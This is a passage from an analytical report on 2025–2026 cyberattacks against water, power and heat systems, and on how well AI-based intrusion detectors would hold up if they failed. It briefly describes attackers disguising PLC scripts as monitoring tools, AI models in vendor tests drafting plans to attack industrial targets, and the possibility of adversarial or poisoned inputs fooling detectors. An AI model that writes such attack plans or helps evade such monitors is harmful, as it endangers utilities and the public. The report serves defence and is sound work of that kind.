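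More than 30 of the water systems affected that week were in Minnesota. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found on a Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump had stopped (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The town used water stored in a tank, and workers got the pump running by hand within a couple of hours. In Clayton County, Georgia, officials issued a brief boil-water advisory after a pumping station failed overnight.

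The disruption in Braham, Minnesota, continued after the outage ended. In the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, the mayor explains that the small staff then had to run the plant manually and could adjust the treatment only on site. Hiring another employee or buying new security technology would strain the town's budget.

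CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, said on 30 July that the attacks had affected utilities of all sizes and led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Even well-run utilities could be exposed through undocumented cellular modems installed by contractors. In August CISA reported that "over 100 internet-exposed systems" had been targeted in July, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Many of the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) had no firewall between them and the internet, according to Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026).

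CISA counted "systems", but SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls them "utilities". One utility can have several systems, so the number of utilities may be lower. The count also covers all the systems that were targeted, and the attackers may have got into fewer.

SecureWorld also reports that, according to CISA, none of the attacks caused significant disruption, and describes them as mostly attempts to look around and gain access. This account fits poorly with the flooding and lost pressure reported to the FBI, and with CISA's own July alert. By "significant", CISA may mean that a large area lost its water or that people fell ill. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI says officials found no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

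US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). As of 12 August, the government had not officially blamed anyone.

None of these accounts describes an IDS or an AI detector either catching an attack or failing to catch one. The attackers made little effort to hide the effects. Operators soon notice a pump that stops or a PLC that locks them out, even without a detector. An earlier alarm would have helped only if it came before the attackers changed the password, which may have been minutes after they connected.

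The FBI and EPA say the extent of the harm depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. They also suggest private cellular networks as one way to protect remote equipment. Nine days later, CERT Polska described how attackers had used such a network to reach the smaller heat plant. The suggestion is still sound for a PLC directly on the internet, provided devices on the private network can't contact each other freely. CERT Polska found that many Polish operators had allowed such contact, and it advises plants to treat a private network they don't control as no more trustworthy than the internet.

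Small utilities are starting to get help. By November, utilities in 26 states were getting free security support (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). McLaughlin also describes a project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to train AI agents to defend water systems from attackers in real time.

### AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

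In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that unnamed attackers were using AI to write programs that can read and change the memory of Siemens PLCs. No damage had been reported, but the agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption.

The attackers disguise the programs as legitimate monitoring tools so that security teams overlook them. This is a form of evasion, but the agencies don't report that the attackers tested the disguise against a machine-learning detector or that it evaded one.

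Several checks the agencies recommend don't depend on what the program looks like. For example, an operator can look for connections from computers that engineers don't use to program PLCs, activity outside working hours, or changes without a matching work order. A program that copies the messages of a real monitoring tool could still fail these checks. But an intruder who had taken over an engineer's computer would pass the first check, and one who waited for working hours could pass the second. At the large Polish heat plant, the intruder did most of the early exploring during business hours.

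According to the agencies, AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such programs. They offer no measurements, but the claim is consistent with the AI-run malware laboratory that Sophos found. Programs written with AI can be clumsy. At the Polish manufacturing company, attackers used a second data-destroying program, which CERT Polska thinks a language model mostly wrote. It skipped parts of each file, apparently to save time, but was much slower than overwriting the whole file.

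### The British power plant

In July 2026 an attack shut down a small British power plant for four days. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). British officials said the shutdown did not threaten the wider grid (Ynetnews, 2026, *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later issued a new warning about operational technology (OT) and the devices that connect it to outside networks (TechRadar, *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline*).

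Nobody has published how the attackers got in, what they changed, or whether the plant had a detector. The plant may have been offline for four days because of damaged equipment, a lack of saved programs, or a cautious decision to keep it offline during the investigation. The case confirms that an attack can keep a power plant offline for days, but it provides no evidence about AI detection.

### The cases compared

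"None reported" in the table means that the published accounts mention none. It doesn't mean that the site had none.

| Case | Way in | Detection in place | What detection did | Physical effect | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Polish heat plant | Remote-access accounts with only a password | EDR and antivirus; use of AI not stated | Flagged password theft months earlier; EDR later halted the data-destroying program | None reported | Canary files |
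| Polish wind and solar farms | Internet-facing firewalls, then factory passwords | None reported | None reported | Loss of remote contact; generation continued | The ruined devices did not run the generators |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Private cellular network, then a factory password | Logs; no detector reported | Logs recorded the scan; no alarm reported | Turbine and process-water system stopped | Quick recovery from saved PLC programs |
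| US PLC tampering, from March 2026 | PLCs exposed to the internet | None reported | None reported | Disruption at some sites; disabled alarms and shutdowns | Not reported |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | PLCs exposed to the internet, often through cellular modems | None reported | None reported | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | Manual operation; stored water in Braham |
| Scripts aimed at Siemens PLCs | Exposed or poorly protected PLCs | None reported | None reported | None reported | Attackers apparently still preparing |
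| British power plant | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Four days offline | Small plant, so little effect on the grid |

Security software is known to have reduced the harm in only one of the seven cases. In most of the others, measures that work without detection, such as a hand-operated pump or a saved program, limited the harm. Most of these sites apparently had no detectors, so the cases don't show that detectors are useless. At the smaller heat plant, there was a week of suspicious activity that a detector could have found.

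### No reported case of a fooled AI detector

None of the accounts of these attacks reports adversarial inputs defeating an AI detector at a utility, or any poisoning, alarm flooding or prompt injection. These accounts cover only a handful of attacks in 2025 and 2026, so a confirmed case could exist elsewhere.

The attackers disguised themselves in ordinary ways. At the large Polish heat plant, they moved between machines by the same route as the staff. They explored the network with tools built into Windows, which CERT Polska says helped them avoid detection. They also added a firewall rule whose name imitated an existing one, and switched off logging for traffic under that rule. These methods make an attack look more normal without requiring mathematics. Nobody has reported whether a learned model examined this activity and judged it harmless.

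At most of the other sites, the attackers had no reason to use a more sophisticated method. An attacker who can log in with a factory password on a network without a detector doesn't need to calculate the smallest change that would fool one. CERT Polska reconstructed nearly the whole route of the attack on the smaller heat plant, from the wind farm's firewall to the stopped turbine, and none of the steps it identified depended on fooling a detector.

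### Why the absence of reports is weak evidence

When a detector misses an attack, the victim may mistake the effects for an accident. Contractors were doing maintenance at the smaller Polish heat plant on the day of the attack, and the plant's staff first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. The staff reported the shutdown only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. Without those other attacks, the one at this plant, which stopped a turbine, might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake.

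CERT Polska advises reporting unexplained failures, but NIS2, the European Union's main cybersecurity law, doesn't always require it, according to The Record.

Attacks and recovery work also destroy evidence. The attackers reset the wind farm's firewall and damaged the PLC through which they had entered the heat plant. The plant's staff erased the logs on the Siemens PLCs when they reset them, a reasonable trade-off for getting the turbine running again. Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, presented the case at the DEF CON security conference. The Record reports that investigators could reconstruct the attackers' route only because one router ran older software that kept its logs through a factory reset. The work took more than three months.

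Showing that an attacker fooled a detector is harder still, because a detector can miss an attack for many reasons. The antivirus software at the large heat plant missed DynoWiper, and CERT Polska could rule out deliberate concealment because it had copies of the program to examine. For a network or process detector, an investigator would need the traffic or readings from the time of the attack, and ideally the exact version of the model. None of the accounts describes such an analysis.

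A lack of public reports can be weak evidence that attackers have not fooled AI detectors at utilities. Suppose they had done so at 20 utilities, and each case independently had a 5% chance of being discovered, correctly explained and published. The probability of seeing no reports would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each case had a 50% chance of becoming public, the probability would be about one in a million. The 5% and 50% figures are invented, but the Polish investigation suggests that the true chance of a case becoming public is low.

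Attackers have also had few opportunities to encounter a learned detector. If 5% of the roughly 100 US water systems targeted in July had one on the relevant network, attackers would have faced only about five, and might have triggered some without anyone reporting it publicly. McLaughlin found that state officials across the country still lack visibility into local water systems, so even 5% may be too high.

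The same problem makes it impossible to conclude that AI detectors hold up well in practice. If an attack has probability *p* of fooling a detector, the chance that *n* thorough investigations all find it wasn't fooled is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Thirty such findings would reasonably rule out a *p* above about 10%, because they would then be less than 5% likely. By the same threshold, a single finding would rule out only a *p* above 95%. The large Polish heat plant is the only candidate among these cases, and it counts only if its EDR used a learned model that contributed to the result.

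Operators could make future cases easier to settle by storing a detector's inputs, scores and model version on a separate system, where an intruder can't erase them. After an attack, investigators could rerun the model on the stored inputs and compare the activity it missed with similar activity it flagged.

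## Which infrastructure is most exposed

The attackers of 2025 and 2026 mostly picked sites that were easy to reach, and few of those sites are known to have had a detector, so attack counts don't show who would suffer most if AI detection failed. That depends on whether an attacker can reach the controls, whether anyone would notice in time, how much harm would follow, and how long it would take to restore service.

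A detector mainly affects the second answer, so its failure matters most where detection was good to begin with.

### Small utilities and large automated operators

The table compares two imaginary operators, using invented numbers. When the detector fails, nobody stops the attack.

| | Small utility | Large operator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customers | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Yearly chance that an attacker reaches the controls | 10% | 1% |
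| Chance of stopping the attack with a working detector | 5% | 80% |
| Days without service after a successful attack | 2 | 2 |
| Expected customer-days lost per year, detector working | 950 | 2,000 |
| Expected customer-days lost per year, detector failed | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The failure raises the expected loss by about 5% at the small utility and fivefold at the large operator. But even after the failure, each customer of the small utility can expect to lose ten times as much service as a customer of the large operator (0.2 days a year against 0.02). The small utility is exposed because it is easy to break into and has little detection, and the large operator is exposed because it has come to depend on its detector.

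Assuming a two-day outage for both operators may understate the large one's exposure, because automation can make it harder to keep working by hand during an outage. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) describes attacks that disabled the Russian systems for tracking animal products. Some meat-packing plants switched to printed certificates and kept working. Others had automated so thoroughly that they had no manual alternative, and many plants stopped for days. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace more human labour in critical infrastructure, which would leave fewer people able to step in.

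### What internet scans count

Scanning services such as Shodan send short queries to addresses across the internet and store the replies. Rodda and Mavroudis searched Shodan for devices that use any of 15 common industrial protocols and found 68,243 worldwide (*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, 2025). Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports an average of about 134,000 devices for early 2026. Bitsight found around 170,000 a month in 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026).

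The highest of these counts is two and a half times the lowest, probably because the companies define an industrial device differently. Counts of a single manufacturer's devices are much closer. Forescout (2026), a security company, found 4,407 exposed Rockwell Automation controllers through Shodan on 3 August 2026. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) reports 4,148 four days earlier, about 6% fewer.

Many exposed devices have nothing to do with essential services. Rodda and Mavroudis's 15 protocols include some for home lighting and ship navigation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)* reports that Censys found more than 40,000 exposed devices in the US. Over half used building-control protocols, and about 18,000 were more likely to control industrial equipment. Some apparent devices are decoys that researchers set up to study attackers, and Shodan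 labels only those it recognises.

Scans also miss devices. Rodda and Mavroudis note that Shodan has trouble identifying equipment that answers on an unusual port or returns no identifying text. Scans of the public internet can't find devices on private cellular networks, such as the PLC at the smaller Polish heat plant.

The biggest gap in the public data is who owns the exposed devices. About 70% of the hosts in the Censys count are on consumer and mobile networks, where the public record names the phone company instead of the operator. A researcher who finds an exposed pump controller may therefore not know whom to warn, and cannot reliably sort the devices by sector. Forescout found 22 exposed controllers in cities that the July 2026 attackers had targeted. Fifteen of them, all in one city, had neighbouring network addresses and identical GPS coordinates. That would fit equipment belonging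 to the local water utility, but Forescout could not confirm the owner.

Control screens sometimes reveal more, such as a place name or a diagram of the process. WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities, cites a Censys finding that 34% of the exposed screens of one common make were related to water. That figure doesn't represent the whole sector, because it covers only one product.

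Exposure is falling in some places. The number of exposed Rockwell controllers fell by 47% between March 2020 and June 2026, but then rose by about 240 by early August. Europe's share of Censys's worldwide count fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026. Since the total grew by 4%, Europe had roughly 4,000 fewer hosts. The US still has more than 40,000, about as many as all of Europe.

### Audits of US water systems

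In October 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General (EPA OIG), the agency's internal watchdog, examined 1,062 drinking water systems from the outside. Each serves at least 50,000 people, and together they serve more than 193 million. The office analysed over 75,000 internet addresses and 14,400 domain names without trying to break in. EPA OIG's *Cybersecurity Concerns Related to Drinking Water Systems* (2024) reports critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 systems, which serve about 26.6 million people, and lesser weaknesses at another 211, which serve over 82.7 million.

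The scoring behind these figures included email security and general upkeep of office computers, so a high-risk finding might have no connection to the pumps. The figures therefore don't mean that attackers could have cut off water to 26.6 million people. An outside scan also can't show whether a utility would notice an intruder. On the other hand, the scan probably missed cellular modems registered to a phone company, which attackers used to get in during 2026.

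The scan also left out nearly all small systems. The US has about 450 large, 4,500 medium-sized and 45,000 small water systems, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article by Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky. The inspector general examined about 2% of all these systems, though that 2% supplies more than half the population. The scan would not have covered a town as small as Braham, Minnesota.

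The article says that about 80% of US water systems lack even basic protections. That figure comes from a senator's press release for two bills, so it is weaker evidence than the scan. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* counts 152,000 public water systems instead of about 50,000, because the legal term also covers places with their own supply, such as schools and campsites.

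Compliance records suggest that many water utilities have not planned for an attack. Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, write an emergency plan and certify to the EPA that they have done both. EPA OIG's *The EPA Met 2018 Water Security Requirements but Needs to Improve Oversight* (2022) found that 19% had not certified. In 2024 the EPA said that over 70% of the systems it had inspected broke these rules, and that some still used default passwords or one login for all staff. That far more systems broke the rules than failed to certify suggests that many utilities had certified inadequate plans, unless inspectors mainly visited utilities they already suspected.

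Few of these systems are getting help. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that just over 100 of the 50,000, or about 0.2%, contacted the Water Watch Center, a new support centre, between August and late November 2026.

### Incident counts and security ratings

Unlike scans and audits, which look for weaknesses, incident counts record actual harm, but only when somebody reports it. Ginter and colleagues counted 57 attacks in 2025 that had physical effects, such as a halted production line, down from 76 in 2024. Fourteen were in transport, and only seven were in oil and gas, water, electricity, and metals and mining combined. These counts don't show whether each transport operator faces a higher risk, because nobody has divided them by the number of operators in each sector.

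Ginter and colleagues used only public reports and deliberately left out hospitals and telephone networks. They included attacks that disabled only office computers if production stopped as a result. Most of the attacks with a known culprit in recent years were ransomware, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment. They left Poland out of the 2025 total as a near miss because heat and electricity kept flowing. However, a turbine did stop at the smaller Polish heat plant, so the total is at least one too low, and the true shortfall is probably much larger. Waterfall, one of the report's two publishers, sells equipment that separates industrial networks from the internet.

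The FBI's figures come from victims' complaints, and published summaries of them disagree. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) reports that health care suffered 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in 2025, for a total of 642 events. TechTarget's *FBI IC3* lists 278 ransomware attacks and the same 182 breaches. Since 278 and 182 add up to 460, the association probably mistook the total for the ransomware figure and so counted the breaches twice.

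Health care had the most ransomware complaints of any critical sector in 2025, but this may partly reflect reporting habits, since US law already requires hospitals to disclose breaches of patient data. The Record reports that complaints represent only a small fraction of ransomware activity, and that ransomware hit 14 of the 16 sectors the US government classes as critical.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rates each sector on how mature its security is and how much society depends on it. Earlier ratings drew on national authorities, companies' own assessments and official statistics. *ENISA NIS360 2026* (Paganini, 2026) reports that maturity improved in all sectors. CADE's *ENISA report highlights uneven cybersecurity maturity across critical sectors under NIS2* lists electricity and telecoms among the most mature sectors and says aviation has joined the top group.

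Seven sectors are in what ENISA calls the "risk zone", where a sector's importance exceeds its ability to defend itself. CyberMaterial names health, rail, shipping and water among them. Rail and water entered the zone because other sectors improved and raised the standard for comparison, not because they got worse. A sector can therefore enter or leave the zone without any change in its own defences.

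### The sectors compared

No public source measures detection by sector, so most cells under "Would anyone notice?" use ENISA's rating of overall security as a rough substitute. The ratings cover the EU, while most of the water and hospital evidence is from the US. An empty cell means that good evidence specific to the sector is hard to find.

| Sector | Can attackers reach it? | Would anyone notice? | How much harm? | How long to recover? |
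|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | EPA OIG: serious weaknesses at 97 of 1,062 larger US systems | CyberMaterial: security lags behind importance | FBI and EPA: lost pressure and flooding | McLaughlin: a couple of hours to restart Braham's pump by hand |
| Electricity: large plants | CERT Polska: remote access with only a password | CADE: among the most mature | CERT Polska: some data lost, no reported loss of heat or power | |
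| Electricity: small wind, solar and battery sites | CERT Polska: internet-facing firewalls with only a password | CERT Polska: no detection reported | CERT Polska: remote control lost, generation continued | |
| Gas and oil | | CADE: gas has improved | | |
| Hospitals | TechTarget: 278 ransomware attacks reported in 2025 | CyberMaterial: security lags behind importance | AHA: disrupted and delayed care | |
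| Transport | Ginter and colleagues: 14 attacks with physical effects in 2025 | CADE: aviation among the most mature; CyberMaterial: rail and shipping lag | Ginter and colleagues: hundreds of flights cancelled or delayed, a ship aground | Ginter and colleagues: up to 16 days at some airports |
| Telecoms | | CADE: among the most mature | CADE: among the sectors society depends on most | |

Water has the clearest evidence of exposure, but officials have also scrutinised it the most, so other sectors may look safer only because they have been examined less. The table's electricity rows are based on a single attack in Poland and include no battery sites. The table omits the British power plant attacked in July 2026 because nobody has published what kind of plant it was.

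The recovery column has the most gaps, although recovery time can matter most. Resetting a PLC and reloading its program can take hours. Replacing a ruined one can take much longer, because many plants use discontinued models and keep only a few spares. Ginter and colleagues warn that a plant that lost most of its old controllers at once might need weeks or months to redesign and test a replacement system. One of the two Rockwell models that attackers targeted at US water utilities went out of production in 2022, according to Forescout. The attackers mostly changed the controllers' settings, and staff could undo those changes.

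### Shared suppliers and networks

A failure at one operator can spread because essential services depend on each other. Water pumps need electricity, power stations need cooling water, and both need telephone networks to reach their unstaffed sites. Pendleton and colleagues add AI to these dependencies, since data centres need power, water and telecoms, and the companies that supply them increasingly use AI to run their own systems. A long blackout could therefore stop a water utility's pumps and also cut the link to its cloud detection service.

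Mobile networks are a less obvious shared dependency. Of the 22 exposed controllers that Forescout found in the targeted cities, 19 used the same carrier. If that carrier's network failed, staff could lose contact with equipment in several cities at once, even without an attack.

Shared software has already caused trouble in transport. In 2025, ransomware disabled a Collins Aerospace system that airlines use at check-in counters and gates in many airports. Even excellent security at the airports could not have protected them. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. SANS warns that engineering firms and equipment vendors often hold trusted access to many sites, so an intruder who breaks into one supplier may gain leverage over dozens of operators.

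A detection vendor can be a shared supplier too. Suppose 100 utilities each use a different detector, and each detector has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, one fails each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 utilities use the same detector, the average is still one failure a year, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. Utilities that normally lend each other staff in an emergency would then all need help at once.

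In 2024, a faulty update from one security vendor, CrowdStrike, disrupted many organisations at once. There does not seem to be public data on how many utilities share a vendor for operational technology (OT) detection, or use vendors that rely on the same cloud. Pendleton and colleagues cite several large cloud outages as evidence that relying on a handful of cloud companies is risky, but they are writing about cloud services in general. A regulator could measure how concentrated OT detection is by asking each operator which vendor and cloud its detection depends on.

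A shared vendor also has advantages. It can notice an attack at one customer and warn the others, and a large company may be a small utility's only realistic source of monitoring.

### AI-written attack plans

Many intruders who reach industrial equipment do little damage because they don't understand it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws this conclusion from roughly forty incidents that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Intruders reached machinery in only a handful of them. In one, an intruder at an Israeli food producer changed valve settings and destroyed the refrigeration compressors. The replacements did not match the originals, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

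AI might supply the knowledge that attackers lack. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on tests that the security company Frenos published in October 2026. Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts.

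The other results varied widely. Three models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, the best foreign one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, so chance can't explain differences this large. Some models may have scored low because they refused to help, but outsiders can't check this because Frenos did not name the models.

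The 90% figure refers to plans that nobody carried out against a plant, so no detector or operator had a chance to interrupt them. Sabin doesn't explain how Frenos decided that a plan had succeeded. Frenos also sells security services, so alarming results are good for its business. But the tests may understate what the models can do, because Frenos used a fairly simple set-up. Its co-founder, Harry Thomas, said that better supporting tools could have raised the scores.

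The tests don't show whether AI helps an attacker evade detection. Paul Shaver of Armadin, another security company, told reporters that AI agents can already explore networks without necessarily setting off alerts, but the article gives no measurements to support this.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). The centre thinks attackers are more likely to use AI to scale up known methods than to find new flaws. However, a week before its report, governments and companies were rushing to fix two serious flaws that researchers had found with AI's help in a programming language used by 70% of websites.

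If the centre is right, small utilities may face the greatest increase in danger. Attackers could already use known methods against their equipment, and a lack of expertise is one of the few things holding them back. A large operator with well-separated networks would still have other barriers, though its detector would probably face more attempted attacks.

### Legal duties by sector

In the US, the law is strictest for the bulk power grid, meaning large power stations and the high-voltage lines that connect them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the security standards, and operators can be fined for breaking those that federal regulators have approved. In 2025 the regulators approved CIP-015-1, which requires operators to monitor traffic inside the networks of their more important control systems for unusual activity, with deadlines beginning in 2028. The standard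 sets no minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate, so an operator could comply with a poor detector. It also doesn't apply to local distribution networks or to most small wind and solar sites.

The water sector has no comparable rule. In 2023 the EPA issued a memo that interpreted existing regulations to cover cybersecurity. It withdrew the memo after Republican-led states and industry groups sued, according to SEJ's *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* (2026). Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky say that the agency lacks clear authority to impose broad requirements. It can still require risk assessments and emergency plans, and it can act on critical flaws in an emergency. The 45,000 smallest systems are exempt from the assessments and plans.

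Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff have introduced a bill that would set stricter security standards for some water systems than for others and provide $600 million a year. Each system would get $12,000 if the money were split equally among 50,000 systems, which would not pay for one employee. The money could pay for more if small utilities shared staff or services.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers far more sectors with one law, including energy, transport, health, water and telecoms. Organisations must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. The directive exempts most organisations with fewer than 50 employees, so many small waterworks are exempt, much as they are in the US. Censys suggests that NIS2 may have contributed to Europe's falling exposure, but cautions that it can't establish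 the cause from its data. France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of the decline, although the directive applies throughout the EU.

Unlike NIS2, which regulates operators, the EU AI Act regulates AI systems. It treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of high-risk systems must protect them against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead them. However, according to the Act's introductory text, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The Act would therefore not normally require these protections for a network detector that only looks for intruders, even if a power station relied on it.

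Process detectors are harder to classify. The same introductory text lists systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component. A detector that monitors pressure for signs of both burst pipes and intruders is not solely for cybersecurity, so it might count as high-risk. But a vendor could sell nearly identical software only as an intrusion detector and avoid the stricter rules.

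## Engineering infrastructure to withstand a failed detector

No law guarantees that a utility's detector works, so engineers have to plan for its failure. They need to know what would still prevent serious harm if the detector reported nothing during an attack. At some plants, a cheap switch or valve with no software would be enough, but at others every remaining safeguard depends on the same sensor, network or supplier as the detector.

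### From the worst outcome back to a barrier

Cyber-informed engineering is a design method from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Engineers start from the physical harm an attacker could cause and look for changes to the equipment that would prevent it, even if the attacker controlled the software. Idaho National Laboratory's *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* sets out four steps, which apply to existing plants as well as new ones. For a town's water tank, they might look like this:

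1. Define the mission and the functions it depends on. The tank has to keep the town supplied, so its water level must stay between two limits.
2. List the digital parts involved, such as the level sensor, the PLC, the drive that sets the pump's speed and the contractor's remote access.
3. Work out the worst consequence if an attacker controlled those parts. The pump might run until the tank overflowed and flooded an electrical room.
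4. Choose a change that prevents that outcome or limits the damage.

For the third step, Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, tell engineers to compare the quantity that can become dangerous, the equipment that can change it and the strength of whatever contains it. For the tank, these are the water level, the pump and the strength of the walls. A barrier can act on any of them. A float switch stops the pump at a fixed level, a smaller pump slows the rise, and an overflow pipe carries excess water to a drain.

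Lampe and Gold describe three ways to add a physical barrier. Engineers can replace the digital control, for example with a mechanical valve that closes as a float rises. They can combine a physical device with the digital control, so that a pump, for example, runs only when both allow it. Or they can leave normal operation to the digital control and add a physical device, such as a pressure-relief valve, that acts only outside the normal range.

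They also advise removing digital features that a plant doesn't need. Many newer pump drives need a software tool to change their settings, which an attacker could also use. Some other drives have small physical switches instead, so an attacker would have to be at the pump to change the settings. The drawback is that maintenance engineers also have to go to the pump to make changes.

Lampe and Gold acknowledge that physical barriers are hard to apply on a large scale because engineers often design each one for a specific situation. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* offers questions for each stage of a system's life instead of a fixed procedure, and it is meant to complement ordinary security standards. The method's benefits are also hard to quantify, and the laboratory asked MITRE in July 2024 to look for ways to measure them, according to its *CIE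 Benefits Quantification*. The case for the method therefore seems to rest more on engineering logic than on measured results.

### The tank that overflows unseen

The water tank in the section on theory has 60 cm of headroom. An attacker who falsifies the level sensor's readings and stays just under the detector's threshold can make the tank overflow after 275 minutes.

A worker who reads a gauge on the tank every 240 minutes would find the error in time. In the worst case, the attack starts just after a reading, and the hidden error reaches 5 + 0.2 × 240 = 53 cm by the next one. That leaves 35 minutes to stop the pump, so a reading 40 minutes late would come after the overflow. Reading the gauge every 120 minutes would limit the error to 29 cm but require 12 visits a day, which is a lot for a tank on a hill outside town.

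The worker also has to measure the tank's level with something the attacker can't alter, such as a dipstick or a transparent tube on the side of the tank, rather than rely on the control-room screen.

Manual readings still depend on the detector, because its threshold is what forces the attacker to go slowly. If the detector has crashed, the attacker can report any level at all. If the pump can raise the water by 2 cm a minute, the tank overflows in 30 minutes, and readings taken every four hours have only about a one-in-eight chance of catching it in that time.

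A float switch doesn't have this weakness. When the water lifts the float, the switch cuts the pump's power. If engineers place it 20 cm above the normal shut-off level, it stops the pump after 75 minutes in the slow attack and after 10 minutes in the fast one, whatever the detector reports.

The switch has to break the pump's circuit directly, because a switch that only sends a signal to the PLC is useless if the attacker has rewritten the PLC's program. A float can also stick, and a maintenance worker might bypass the switch and forget to reconnect it, so somebody has to lift the float by hand from time to time and check that the pump stops. This switch doesn't help against an attacker who falsely reports a high water level so that the PLC lets the tank run dry. A second switch near the bottom, wired to start the pump, would guard against that.

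### Protective layers and their costs

A float switch prevents one kind of harm at one tank. The layers in the table protect more of the plant, but each has drawbacks and can fail.

| Layer | What it does | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing internet exposure | Keeps outsiders from reaching PLCs directly | Less convenient remote access | A contractor installs an undocumented modem |
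| Network zones | Slow an intruder moving from the office to the PLCs | Firewalls and someone to maintain their rules | The rules allow too much, or the intruder has a valid account |
| One-way links | Let data out of the plant but nothing in | Special hardware; no remote repairs over the link | Someone adds a two-way connection for convenience |
| Separate safety systems | Shut equipment down at dangerous limits | Extra sensors and controllers, regular tests, some false shutdowns | An attacker reaches them over a shared network |
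| Manual operation | Keeps the service running without PLCs | Staff, training and hand controls | Too few people, or people who have forgotten how |
| Spare controllers and tested backups | Shorten an outage | Parts, storage and time for practice restores | The backup is outdated or contains the attacker's changes |

Taking control systems off the public internet is probably the best-value measure for most small utilities. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* lists it first, followed by changing default passwords. Where staff need remote access, it recommends using a private connection with a phishing-resistant second login step and closing unused accounts.

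Zones work only if the rules between them are strict. The rules were lax on the private cellular network through which attackers reached the smaller Polish heat plant, and CERT Polska believes such settings are common outside Poland too.

A one-way link suits a detector well because it can carry a copy of the plant's data to the office or the cloud, and an intruder who takes over the detector there can't send commands back through it. For the same reason, the detector can't use the link to block anything in the plant. An operator who wants automatic blocking has to put it inside the plant or give up the one-way protection.

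Digital safety systems are less independent than they may seem, because attackers can reach them too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) lists the Triton malware of 2017, which targeted the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. A relief valve or float switch has no program for malware to change, but it can enforce only simple limits. If a chemical reactor needs a safety system that evaluates several readings at once, engineers can at least keep that system off the control network.

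For manual operation, Lampe and Gold recommend a switch at each machine with positions for hand, off and automatic, along with written procedures and regular drills. The hand position has to bypass the PLC for the same reason the float switch does.

Operators also need to practise restoring from backups. The Australian Signals Directorate advises them to keep tested copies of controller software, settings and processes offline, and to store spare equipment where staff can reach it quickly. The smaller Polish heat plant recovered within hours because it had saved copies of its PLC programs. A copy made after an intruder got in might restore the intruder's changes as well, so operators should keep some older copies.

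### Running the plant in isolation

Under the Australian guidance, operators should prepare to disconnect their most important OT from the internet, the office network and suppliers for three months without interrupting essential services. In May 2026 the US launched a programme with the same name, CI Fortify. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that US operators are told to assume that telecoms, internet and suppliers are unreliable and that attackers are already inside the OT network. In DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026), a CISA official explains that the programme is about what to do when cybersecurity fails. The programme is not binding, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026)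 predicts that it will come up in later lawsuits and insurance disputes.

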